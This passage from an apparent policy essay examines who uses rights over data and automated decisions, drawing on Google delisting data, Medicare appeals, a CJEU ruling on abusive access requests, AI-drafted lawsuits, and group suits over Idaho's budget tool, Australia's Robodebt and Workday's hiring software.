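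The proposals mostly tell governments what to invest in and whom to include. Article 196 of Brazil's constitution did much the same for health, but judges turned it into an individual entitlement. If a country wrote a right to AI into its constitution in equally broad terms, its courts could do the same, and the first lawsuits would probably determine which AI services the state paid for.

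## Records of who uses individual rights over data and automated decisions

Many people have already used rights that resemble those over AI decisions. Google has published an analysis of five years of requests to remove search results, and US health insurers have to report how many of their refusals patients appeal. In both cases the company is the first to review the complaint, as the deployer of an AI system would be. Neither record includes claimants' incomes, so researchers have to infer wealth from other signs, as they do for right-to-health claimants in Brazil.

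### Requests to remove search results

In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice created the "right to be forgotten". Europeans can ask a search engine to stop showing a page in the results for their name if the information is, for example, inaccurate or no longer relevant, and if their privacy outweighs the public's interest in it. The page itself stays online. People apply to Google through an online form, and a human reviewer decides.

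Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019), in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, analysed the requests that Google received in the five years to May 2019. They all worked for Google, which had an interest in looking careful, but nobody outside the company could have done the study. They found that 502,648 requesters had asked Google to remove about 3.2 million pages, and that it had removed 44.5% of them.

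The thousand most frequent requesters, 0.2% of the total, asked for 16.3% of the pages and obtained 23.4% of the removals. They were mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, which clients pay to improve the search results for their names. By contrast, about 35% of requesters named a single page, and three-quarters named five or fewer.

These percentages imply that Google agreed to delist about 64% of the pages submitted by frequent requesters and 41% of those submitted by everyone else. Simple mistakes may explain much of the gap. From 2016, Google rejected 25.8% of requests because of an error by the requester, such as an incomplete web address or a page that wasn't in its index. If ordinary requesters made all of these errors, Google accepted about 59% of their valid requests, close to the rate for frequent requesters. In that case, frequent requesters did better mainly because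 they knew how to fill in the form, which Google could easily teach everyone.

The 0.2% figure also overstates how concentrated the benefits were, because a law firm counts as one requester however many clients it has. The frequent requesters asked for the removal of about 530 pages each. These thousand requesters could have represented more than 100,000 people if a typical client wanted five pages removed, but only a thousand or two if a typical client wanted several hundred removed. The study doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth, but either way many of these people could pay somebody to make requests for them.

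The frequent requesters' share seems to have grown. In an earlier Google report from 2018, quoted by Search Engine Land, the top thousand made 14.6% of requests and obtained 20.8% of removals. Of everyone who made a request in the five years, 35% first applied in the first year and only 14% in the last, although the number of pages requested hardly changed after the first year. People who already knew how to use the right, or had hired someone who did, were making a growing share of the requests.

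Use also varied a lot by country. Google received requests covering about 12 pages for every thousand internet users in France, compared with about seven in Germany and the United Kingdom. Some of this variation probably reflects what people had to complain about. Italian and British newspapers name people in crime stories more often, and requesters there were about three times as likely to target news sites as requesters in France and Germany.

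Google's review did restrain some powerful requesters. Google removed 77.2% of the pages that minors asked about and 46.5% for other private individuals, but only 13.2% for politicians and officials. Companies got nothing removed, because the right doesn't cover them. Private individuals who could afford a reputation agency faced no similar limit, and it is hard to see how Google could have set one.

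There is also little sign that the professionals' requests delayed everyone else's. Google took a median of 85 days to decide requests in the first two months, but six days from 2017 on. It could hire and train reviewers as requests came in. A health ministry with a fixed budget for medicines can't do that as easily, and neither could many welfare offices.

Requests about directory sites, which republish people's addresses and phone numbers, fell steeply after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. People made no further requests about four-fifths of the directory sites they had complained about before then. Bertram and colleagues checked 500 of the most frequently targeted of these sites and found only 54.6% still online. They think the new law is the likely reason.

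If the law caused these sites to close, a general rule removed information about everybody on them, including people who had never heard of the form. A successful request to Google hid only one page from searches for one name. But small directory sites also close for other reasons, and the study had no comparison group, so the law may explain only part of the closures.

### Appeals against refused care

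In the United States, Medicare Advantage insurers require patients to get approval before many treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) uses figures that insurers must report to the federal government. The figures cover every refusal, whether a person or a computer made it, so they indicate how patients respond to refusals but not how good AI decisions are.

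In 2024 insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients, or doctors acting for them, appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 successes, so about 9% of refusals were at least partly reversed.

The other 3.6 million refusals stood because nobody appealed. These patients would probably have won less often than those who did appeal, but even at half the success rate, nearly 1.5 million more would have won something, almost four times as many as did.

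Losing appeals apparently did little to change how often insurers refused requests. More than eight in ten appeals succeeded in every year from 2019 to 2024, but insurers refused 7.4% of requests in 2022 and 7.7% in 2024, with a dip in between. Centene, one of the largest insurers, lost 95.5% of its appeals in 2024 and still had the second-highest refusal rate, 12.3%. KFF points out that a successful appeal may only mean that the original request lacked some paperwork, in which case there is no bad rule to change. Even then, an insurer that loses nineteen in twenty appeals for that reason could ask for the paperwork earlier. The refusal rates fit the prediction that defendants will comply in individual cases without changing their policies, at least while so few people complain.

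Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires permission for only a few services. In 2022 the share of refusals that people appealed varied greatly from one service to another.

| Refused service | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance trips | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Some hospital outpatient treatment | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Medical equipment, such as powered wheelchairs | 1.5% | 63.9% |

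People appealed least about equipment, where they were most likely to win, perhaps partly because only those with very strong cases bothered. Officials who used the number of appeals to decide which refusals to check would have started with ambulances. The ambulance rules apply to repeated, scheduled journeys, so a company that loses permission for one patient loses a series of fares. That gives it a good reason to appeal, and it has plenty of practice. If this drove the ambulance appeals, their number reflects who had money at stake more than where the mistakes were.

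None of this can be broken down by income, because insurers report totals for each contract, not each patient. The closest substitute is a comparison between insurance programmes. KFF's later analysis of 2025 data covers 14 insurers with about 71 million members, according to MedCity News (2026). Insurers refused 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 18% on the government-run marketplaces. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* reports that 67%, 47% and 43% of appeals succeeded, respectively.

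So insurers refused Medicaid members slightly more often than Medicare Advantage members, and the members who appealed won much less often. That is what one would expect if poorer people had less help with their appeals. However, marketplace customers, who generally earn more than Medicaid members, did slightly worse again. The programmes also have different rules and cover people of different ages who need different care. I would therefore put little weight on this comparison as evidence about income. (The 2025 percentages come from a different set of reports, so they also don't show that Medicare Advantage has become much stricter since 2024.)

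The agency that runs Medicare is testing more detailed reports, broken down by plan and type of service, and expects to require them from all insurers in 2027. Researchers could then compare plans whose members are mostly poor with other plans.

### Brillen Rottler and serial claimants

The people who use a right most are not necessarily rich, nor have they necessarily paid for help. On 19 March 2026, the Court of Justice considered a different kind of frequent claimant.

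In March 2023, a man living in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany, according to Mondaq's *When GDPR Rights Are Used Strategically*. Thirteen days later he sent an access request, asking what data the company held about him. Brillen Rottler refused, saying that reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters showed he had joined many companies' newsletters, asked for his data and then claimed compensation. He replied that his request was legitimate and demanded at least €1,000 for the harm the refusal had caused him.

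Brillen Rottler took the man, known only as TC, to the local court in Arnsberg. The GDPR lets a company refuse "excessive" requests and gives repeated requests as an example, but this was TC's first request to the company. The local court asked the Court of Justice whether a first request could be excessive, and whether a breach of the right of access could entitle a person to compensation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A request for access to one's own personal data* (2026) explains that a request is abusive if the person made it to artificially create the conditions for a compensation claim, rather than to learn how the company was using the data and check that the use was lawful. The company has to prove this. A court should consider whether the person had to hand over the data, why they did so, how soon the request followed, and how they behaved. It may also consider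 public information that the person has sent many such requests to different companies and then claimed compensation.

The ruling in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) confirms that people can claim compensation when a company breaches their right of access. The harm can be losing control over their data or not knowing whether the company has used it. But claimants must show that they actually suffered this harm, and they get nothing if their own conduct was its main cause. The Court of Justice only interprets the law, so it left the Arnsberg court to decide whether TC's request was abusive.

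Lawyers who advise companies have warned them not to expect too much from the ruling. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that the Court said "excessive" should be read narrowly and set a high threshold. *Brillen Rottler*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, says that companies need documented evidence for each refusal and can't refuse requests in bulk. It also points out that there was a lot of public information about TC. A small shop that gets a similar email from a stranger would have much less evidence.

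Serial claims fit the rule that people sue when the probability of winning times the benefit exceeds the money and effort it takes. For somebody who has never made an access request, €1,000 may not be worth the trouble of learning the law and arguing with a company, let alone paying a lawyer. Somebody who has made fifty requests already has the letters written. Suppose a serial claimant signs up to 100 newsletters and 20 of the companies each pay €500 to settle (invented numbers). The claimant makes €10,000 for little work. A person with no money could do this, and would have more reason to than a rich person.

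In Galanter's terms, a serial claimant is a repeat player, and the small shop may be the one-shotter. So if companies take more care with the people most likely to claim, some of that care will go to people with time and practice, who aren't necessarily well off and weren't necessarily harmed.

Serial claims could still do some good, since a company that fears them may set up a proper system for answering everyone's requests. It could also just pay the claimants. I don't know which is more common, and we can't tell from the case.

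The Court of Justice's ruling should do fairly little to hinder ordinary claimants. It limits claims based on the claimant's purpose and requires the defendant to prove bad intent, so the limit falls mainly on people who abuse the right. A woman refused a loan, for example, had to give the bank her data, wants to know what went wrong, and has no history of similar claims. The STF's 2024 criteria, by contrast, put the burden of proof on the patient.

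She may still struggle to get compensation. The law firm DLA Piper reads the judgment as requiring more than an assertion of distress. If the bank ignores her request, she has to show that not knowing what the file says harmed her in itself, which is hard to do while she still doesn't know.

Ferraz predicted that judges would narrow a right once many people used it. This is a mild example, though Ferraz was thinking of expensive rights. AI tools make a sharp rise in claims more likely, which would be a stronger test of whether courts stay this careful.

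### Claims written with AI

An AI tool that writes a complaint in a few minutes makes claiming easier and cheaper for everybody. On the theory set out earlier, that should bring more claimants, poorer claimants, and smaller claims. The best evidence comes from American federal courts, where people can file civil cases without a lawyer but used to find it very difficult.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner federal civil cases. For nearly two decades, about 11% involved someone without a lawyer, but the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. Cases involving someone without a lawyer averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers stayed about the same. This suggests that most of the additional people without lawyers would not otherwise have sued, though some may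 have sued without a lawyer instead of with one.

The growth in lawsuits without lawyers came in cases where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure. There was almost none in patent and securities cases. All but six states had more cases without lawyers in 2025 than in any year before 2023, so a local change in court rules can't explain the growth.

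Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 randomly chosen complaints, 200 from each year, through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers, probably a disproportionate number, so the share among people without lawyers could well be higher.

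Not everyone accepts that AI is the cause. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that household debt rose over the same period, and that people who can't pay a credit card bill can't pay a lawyer. It also says that filings by people without lawyers rose from 10% to 14% of the total between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. Another possible cause is that federal agencies stopped bringing many consumer and civil rights cases in 2025, which left people to sue for themselves.

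The debt explanation fits the data poorly, because people who fall behind on their debts mostly get sued, which should have increased the number of defendants without lawyers. In Shah and Levy's data that number fell from 4,650 to 3,896 a year, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers nearly doubled. However, the data don't cover state courts, where most debt cases are filed. The retreat of the agencies may well have added to the 2025 figure, but the share had already risen to 14.5% in 2024. The response also questions whether detection software works on legal documents. The software wrongly flagged only one of 800 old complaints, which is decent evidence that it does, although it could still miss a lot of AI text. I think AI probably caused a good part of the increase, but nobody can yet say how much.

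#### Who files, and whether they win

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) looks more closely at who the new claimants are. It covers about 2.8 million federal cases and finds almost the same rise in plaintiffs without lawyers, from 11.3% to 16.9%. Cohen-Sasson also scored 12,842 complaints for signs of AI writing, such as sentences of very even length and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints written without a court form, the share with high scores was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before.

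Of the high-scoring complaints, 79% came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the rest. So the tools seem to bring in new people, rather than only helping habitual litigants file more.

It is less clear whether they bring in poor people. Americans who can't afford the filing fee, now $405, can ask the court to waive it. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers who got a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% after, and Cohen-Sasson concludes that the increase in cases doesn't come mainly from people in financial difficulty. But the number of poor plaintiffs may still have risen, because plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after ChatGPT, up from 4,152 before. If the waiver shares apply to all these cases, cases with a waiver rose 31%, from about 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter, and cases without one rose 72%, from about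 2,400 to 4,120.

This is roughly the pattern of the health suits outside Rio Grande do Sul. Making it cheaper to claim helped poorer people, but it helped middle-income people more. Part of the reason may be that writing the claim was not the only obstacle, since someone who works long hours and doesn't know that the law gives them a claim won't ask a chatbot to write one.

Most of the new claimants lose. In Shah and Levy's data, people without lawyers won a judgment in under 1% of the cases that ended within six months, both before and after the change. Judges dismissed about 60% before and 63% after. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and because there were twice as many cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter. Some of these people presumably got something worth having, although the court data don't record what they got.

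Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-like complaints in cases that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the others, even though the AI-like ones cited about 37% more law. One explanation is that the tools persuade people to file weak claims. Another is that federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and chatbots supply citations more readily than the facts of a person's situation. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds that people without lawyers lack knowledge of procedure, and that some of their filings cite cases that don't exist. The comparison covers only cases that finished quickly, and most of the complaints date from 2023 to 2025. The tools have improved a lot since then, so I wouldn't assume the gap will last.

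The share of plaintiffs without lawyers *fell* by 2.3 points in Social Security cases, where people challenge a refusal of benefits. These are the federal cases most like a challenge to a welfare office's AI system. Shah and Levy put them in their "complex" group, the half of cases that people less often brought without a lawyer before the tools arrived. (Their conclusion lists benefits appeals among the categories that grew most, which seems inconsistent with this fall.) Social Security claimants have to find a legal mistake in an existing record instead of telling a story. A person contesting an AI decision would have to do something similar, with a record that the deployer holds. A drafting tool can't read that record until the deployer hands it over, which makes the access request more important.

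#### What the volume does to courts and reviewers

The new cases take up court time even when they fail. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the motions, responses and orders recorded in each case. By mid-2025, cases without lawyers produced 158% more entries per court in their first six months than before the tools arrived, because there were more cases and each had 38% more entries. Cases with lawyers had 23% more entries each, so lawyers are probably using the tools too. Cases still finish about as fast as before, so judges must be working harder or giving each document less attention.

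The largest surge of filings so far came from a lawyer. ECIJA's *AI in the courts* (2026) reports that one lawyer in Chile used an AI tool to file nearly 38,000 documents in two days. That is almost as many as the cases that Americans without lawyers brought to federal court in all of 2025. Civil judges in Santiago asked the Supreme Court for urgent measures, possibly including a ban on this use of AI. Lawyers and litigants who go to court often can use drafting tools too, and they have far more to file.

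The available totals for Colombia don't show the same effect on health claims. According to Universidad del Rosario's *La IA solo debe apoyar las decisiones judiciales, no sustituirlas* (2026), the Constitutional Court received about 160 tutelas a day for possible review in its early years, 2,400 in 2019 and 5,000 in 2026. The number grew by about 11% a year from 2019 to 2026, close to the rate of about 10% a year from the early 1990s to 2019. Sur's *Las tutelas, el termómetro de un sistema de salud que no aprende*, an opinion piece, blames the increase in health tutelas on insurers and on a Congress that won't reform them.

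This makes sense if the difficulty of filing a claim is what matters. A tutela was already easy to write without AI, so an AI tool saves a Colombian much less work than it saves an American in federal court. When Colombian judges have complained about AI, lawyers were at fault. The Supreme Court fined one lawyer for citing rulings that don't exist, as El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema toma decisión histórica* reports, and rejected another's criminal appeal because it was mostly generic AI text, according to OlarteMoure's *IA-prepared cassation appeal dismissed by the Court* (2026).

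In Brazil, a claim for medicines needs a lawyer, so drafting tools would mostly reach patients through public defenders. They might help defenders gather the evidence that the STF now requires, since the tools are good at searching for randomised trials and overworked defenders have little time to do it.

The tools may do the most good in insurance appeals. Medicare Advantage patients rarely appeal, but they win four in five of the appeals they make. Federal plaintiffs without lawyers, by comparison, file many claims and win very few. An appeal letter also takes much less work than a lawsuit, and the patient's doctor has most of the evidence. If appeals from poorer people became common, deployers would also have less reason to steer their reviewers towards the better off. In the earlier welfare office example, checking poorer people's refusals would start to save staff time once about one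 in eight of those wrongly refused appealed. The example assumed that one in fifty would.

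## Case studies of group lawsuits over automated systems

Correcting an automated system costs little per person, so one group lawsuit could help everyone affected, while individual appeals help only the people who file them. Three suits give some evidence of whether this happens. They concern a formula that set disability budgets in Idaho, automated welfare debts in Australia, and hiring software sold by the American company Workday. Only the Workday suit involves AI in the current sense. Idaho's formula ran on a spreadsheet and Australia's system used simple averaging, but both decided cases by rule for thousands of people, who struggled to contest the results.

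### Idaho's disability budgets

About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho took part in a programme in which Medicaid pays for support so they can live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each year the state's health department sets a spending limit for each person. An assessor records how much help the person needs with things like eating and using the toilet, and software uses the answers to calculate a dollar amount. For one woman, the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made further adjustments to reach a total.

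The department built this tool badly, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The department started with the records of 3,512 people but could use only 733 of them. One rejected record listed a $24 million budget for one person. Staff estimated that the tool would set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people, but never checked the actual number. Human reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, until the department abolished those reviews.

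Participants could still appeal, but many would have struggled greatly to enforce an individual entitlement. Among the participants, 859 had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. A service coordinator testified that none of the coordinator's clients could manage an appeal alone and that most couldn't read the notice.

The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, sued in January 2012, with private firms working for free. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the department had refused to disclose the formula because it was a "trade secret". A judge stopped the cuts for the plaintiffs. The ACLU of Idaho then complained that the department had stopped sending faulty notices to the group's clients but was still sending them to everyone else in the programme. That is the plaintiffs' account, but one would expect a defendant to act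 this way when an order covers only the people who sued. The group asked for a class action, in which 16 people represented all the participants, and the judge extended the order to everyone.

In 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, in breach of the constitution. He ordered the department to improve and test the tool, give written reasons when it refused an appeal, and make sure that someone competent had agreed to help each person who appealed. The two sides then reached a settlement, which the judge approved in January 2017.

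Every participant gained something without filing a claim. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011 until a new system is ready. The department also pays and trains people to help with appeals, and participants can see their full assessments. If the order had covered only the 16 plaintiffs, at least 344 people with inadequate budgets would have got nothing. Newcomers are less protected because they have no earlier budget and presumably get their first one from the old tool.

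The department has still not replaced that tool. The settlement aimed for a new one within two years, and in 2020 the judge set a deadline of June 2022, but the department missed both dates. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) explains why. A condition on federal pandemic money would have required the department to run the old and new assessments side by side, and officials decided to wait without asking the judge for more time. Meanwhile, the publisher of the new assessment refused to let participants see its manual. The judge ruled that participants must be able to see it in some circumstances, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to look for another assessment.

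The judge found the department in contempt in March 2025 but considered the decision close. Officials had made serious efforts, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had belonged to the working group that reviewed the assessment before the department chose it. He ordered the department to pay a year of the lawyers' monitoring fees. After thirteen years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise agreements to reform whole departments. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) reports that the department has gone "back to square one".

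In 2022, legislators raised the rates paid to companies that support disabled people at home, partly to prepare for the new system. According to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026), they have now cut those rates by $21.8 million, and some justified the cut by pointing out that the new system never arrived. One provider warned that companies would close, which could leave people with fewer providers to spend their protected budgets on. By delaying the new system, the lawsuit gave legislators a reason for the cut, but they were looking for savings across Medicaid anyway.

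The ruling on the manual could matter outside Idaho. The ACLU of Idaho says 20 states and the District of Columbia use the same assessment. The ruling doesn't bind them, so people there would need lawyers to make the same argument.

### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used tax records to estimate what people had earned while on benefits, often by averaging their income over the year. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose the job, and claim benefits in the second half. Averaged over the whole year, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student would seem to have earned that much while on benefits and would get a bill.

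The government later admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them paid a total of A$751 million, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, partly under pressure from private debt collectors.

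From 2019, Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000, led a class action run by the private law firm Gordon Legal. In November 2019 the government conceded a separate test case that Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, had brought for Deanna Amato. That month it also stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and in 2020 it announced refunds. The two suits overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, but the Amato case is good evidence that one person's claim can end a system. Every averaged debt had the same legal flaw, so after conceding one, the government could hardly defend the rest.

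The class action therefore mostly concerned what the government owed on top of the refunds. The first settlement, in 2021, was for A$112 million including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. It paid interest to some of those affected, and the government promised not to pursue certain invalid debts. SBS reports that a Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later uncovered information that the settlement had not taken into account. Gordon Legal appealed against its own settlement in 2024 and negotiated a second one.

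Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the terms the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs, and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. The compensation alone is more than four times the whole first settlement. A change of government probably helped. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the party that had lost office.

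The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who didn't register by 6 March 2026 would not be entitled to claim a share of this money, though the administrators accepted late registrations until mid-May. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 people are sharing the A$475 million. That is an average of A$3,800 each, compared with about A$1,100 if all 433,000 had been eligible and had registered, so those who registered received more because others didn't.

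There seems to be no data on who failed to register. Nearly everyone involved had been on benefits, so wealth is unlikely to be the main difference between those who registered and those who didn't. Notices went out by post, email, text message and an online government inbox. The people they missed would probably have been those who had moved, were ill, or had stopped opening letters from the agency that pursued them. Some of these people may have suffered most from the scheme.

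People who chose a fixed sum in compensation should get it between October 2026 and March 2027, but payments based on individual assessments won't start until mid-2028, nine years after the class action began. The judge thanked two mothers for their part in the case, whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. More than 11,500 organisations use its products. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advertisement and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Employers can switch it on or off.

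Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform starting in 2017 and got none. He sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability, and four other applicants over forty joined him. He has private lawyers, who in such cases usually get paid only if they win. Federal agencies are now less likely to bring a case like this. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that a presidential order of April 2025 told them to stop using the legal theory Mobley's case relies on, which holds that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended them.

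In May 2025 the judge let Mobley notify other applicants over forty and invite them to join the age claim. Workday had objected that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the judge answered that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. People have to sign up individually for this type of suit, and more than 15,000 had done so by November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Even if only a million applicants qualified, that would be 1.5% of them.

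No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates, and none has ordered Workday to change it. In November 2026 the company asked the judge to break up the group, which would leave each of the 15,000 members to sue alone. It also opposed a request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it says would include millions of applicants. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

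Workday argues mainly that most of the people who joined the group can't show that its AI ever scored them. Members must have been scored, sorted, ranked or screened by the software, and a rejected applicant has no way of knowing whether that happened. Workday says that 112 of the employers involved had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. If applications were spread evenly among those employers, the features would have affected fewer than one in five applications.

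Workday adds that applicants report the same result, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is weak evidence, since people joined the suit because employers kept rejecting them. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews, with and without the feature. But Workday also says that the data it handed over contain no ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore didn't analyse age.

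The plaintiffs have also had trouble getting other evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that in May 2026 a magistrate judge let Workday keep its own bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results. The ruling gives other companies a reason to have their lawyers run such tests. In Idaho, by contrast, the courts made the state disclose its formula, largely because the constitution requires a government to explain why it is cutting someone's benefits, a right that job applicants don't have against a software company.

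Some of the trouble was the lawyers' own fault. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. They had received Workday's customer list in October 2025 but had not demanded documents from any customer. The lawyers disputed this, and Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that they were in talks with other firms and with the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of a large organisation for older Americans. They have won some arguments since, and Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July the judge refused to let Workday appeal early against a ruling that job applicants can bring this kind of age claim.

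### How the suits compare with the health orders

The number of people who benefit depends heavily on whether they have to come forward.

| Remedy | People it might have covered | People who came forward | Do the others benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, protected budgets | about 3,600 | 16 | Yes |
| Robodebt, second settlement | up to 433,000 | about 125,000 | No |
| Workday, age claim | unknown, perhaps millions | more than 15,000 | No |

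The Robodebt figures make the outcome look worse than it was, because people who didn't register still had their debts refunded or cancelled. But a group lawsuit that people must join shares some of the weakness of individual claims, since each person must learn about it, recognise that it applies to them, and act before a deadline. Joining one spares people the cost of a lawyer and most of the burden of proof, which probably explains why so many more people registered over Robodebt than usually sue individually.

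All three suits relied on someone willing to fund them. The ACLU's role in Idaho was much like the Treatment Action Campaign's in the South African nevirapine case. The Robodebt class action also benefited greatly from the Royal Commission, which could demand evidence that a private firm had not obtained. Without such an inquiry, or a large organisation behind them from the start, Workday's opponents made no progress for much of 2025.

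Governments obeyed quickly when the remedy was to stop doing something. Idaho restored the old budgets, and Australia stopped averaging incomes. But Idaho has failed for more than nine years to build a fair replacement, much as Brazilian officials seldom finished the sewage systems that judges ordered. Whether a government had a ready alternative probably explains much of the difference, as it did in Pi and colleagues' disputes. Australia could give up its method of estimating debts, but Idaho still needs a way to divide its money among 3,600 people.

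The Idaho case is also a reason not to expect too much from court supervision, since it had both the public monitoring and the outside organisations that Rodríguez-Franco and Rodríguez-Garavito recommend. From late 2024 it also had a special master, an expert appointed by the judge to move the work along, who had to consult the people who use the programme. Supervision protected people from the old tool in the meantime, which was a great benefit to them, but it hasn't produced a new one.

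Landau's objection to orders against cuts doesn't apply to Idaho or Robodebt, because those cases involved people on Medicaid or welfare benefits, and the gains went mainly to people with little money. If Mobley wins, the gains will be spread much more widely, since people at every income level apply for jobs.

### Fees and the choice of cases

Lawyers did not take most of the money in either settled case, though critics of class actions often say they do. Legal costs were about 2.5% of the second Robodebt settlement, and the government pays them on top of the compensation. The administration budget is more open to criticism, because it could reach A$60 million, or A$480 for each person who registered, and the firm that brought the case also runs the payments. The firm can answer that assessing individual losses is slow and that anyone who prefers a quick fixed sum can choose one.

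Idaho pays the plaintiffs' lawyers under a federal law for civil rights cases. The judge awarded $400,234 in 2016 for four years' work and another $115,380 later, a total of about $143 per participant, none of which came directly out of participants' budgets. The state wanted to withhold $173,547 of the first award, including the cost of investigating the budget tool. The judge refused because the plaintiffs could not have won without understanding the tool. Who pays for such investigations matters a lot in disputes over AI, where expert analysis may be the largest expense.

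A cheap settlement may be a more serious danger than high fees. A firm that has worked on a case for years without pay has good reason to accept a reasonable offer, even if it doesn't yet know how bad the defendant's conduct was. The first Robodebt settlement may be an example, though Gordon Legal deserves credit for reopening the matter. Judges have to approve such settlements, but the judge in 2021 didn't have the Royal Commission's evidence either.

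Critics also say that law firms choose the cases that pay. The usual reply, which is partly right, is that a case pays when a defendant has harmed many people, so a firm seeking profit will often end up where it can do the most good. Suppose a firm expects to spend A$2 million on a case, has an even chance of winning, and would keep a quarter of the proceeds. It breaks even only if the claims are worth A$16 million in total. If each person lost A$2,000, about what the average person paid under Robodebt, the firm would need 8,000 claimants.

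The firm would not find it worthwhile to sue over a system that did the same harm to 3,600 people, the size of Idaho's programme, or over one whose victims mainly want a fair decision rather than money. Laws that make the losing side pay the winner's lawyers by the hour help with such cases, because the fee doesn't depend on how much the victims lost. Campaign groups also help, because they choose cases for reasons other than the fee. But the federal law used to pay the Idaho lawyers covers civil rights claims, not every dispute with a bank or an insurer, and campaign groups can take only a few cases.

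Two of the three famous suits ended with real gains, but that isn't a success rate, because researchers and journalists rarely write about suits that judges dismiss early and can't write about those that lawyers decline. There seems to be no count of ordinary suits over automated systems comparable to de Barcellos's count of sewage cases. Such a count would be harder to make, since many complaints don't mention software, often because the plaintiff doesn't know it was involved.

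## Enforcement designs in AI and data protection law

None of the three group suits relied on a law written for automated decisions. The Idaho plaintiffs used the constitution, for example, and the applicants suing Workday are using a law against age discrimination. Legislators have also written rules specifically for automated decisions, mostly in the European Union. These rules differ in who must act, how many people a remedy reaches, what it costs the claimant, and what stops people from filing repeated claims for money.

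### Article 22 of the GDPR and the right to an explanation

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may not let a machine alone make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on someone unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a specific law allows it, or the person has explicitly agreed. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treated this as a ban that binds organisations whether or not anyone invokes it. It also held that a credit score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq explains, so a lender can't avoid Article 22 just by buying its scores from another company.

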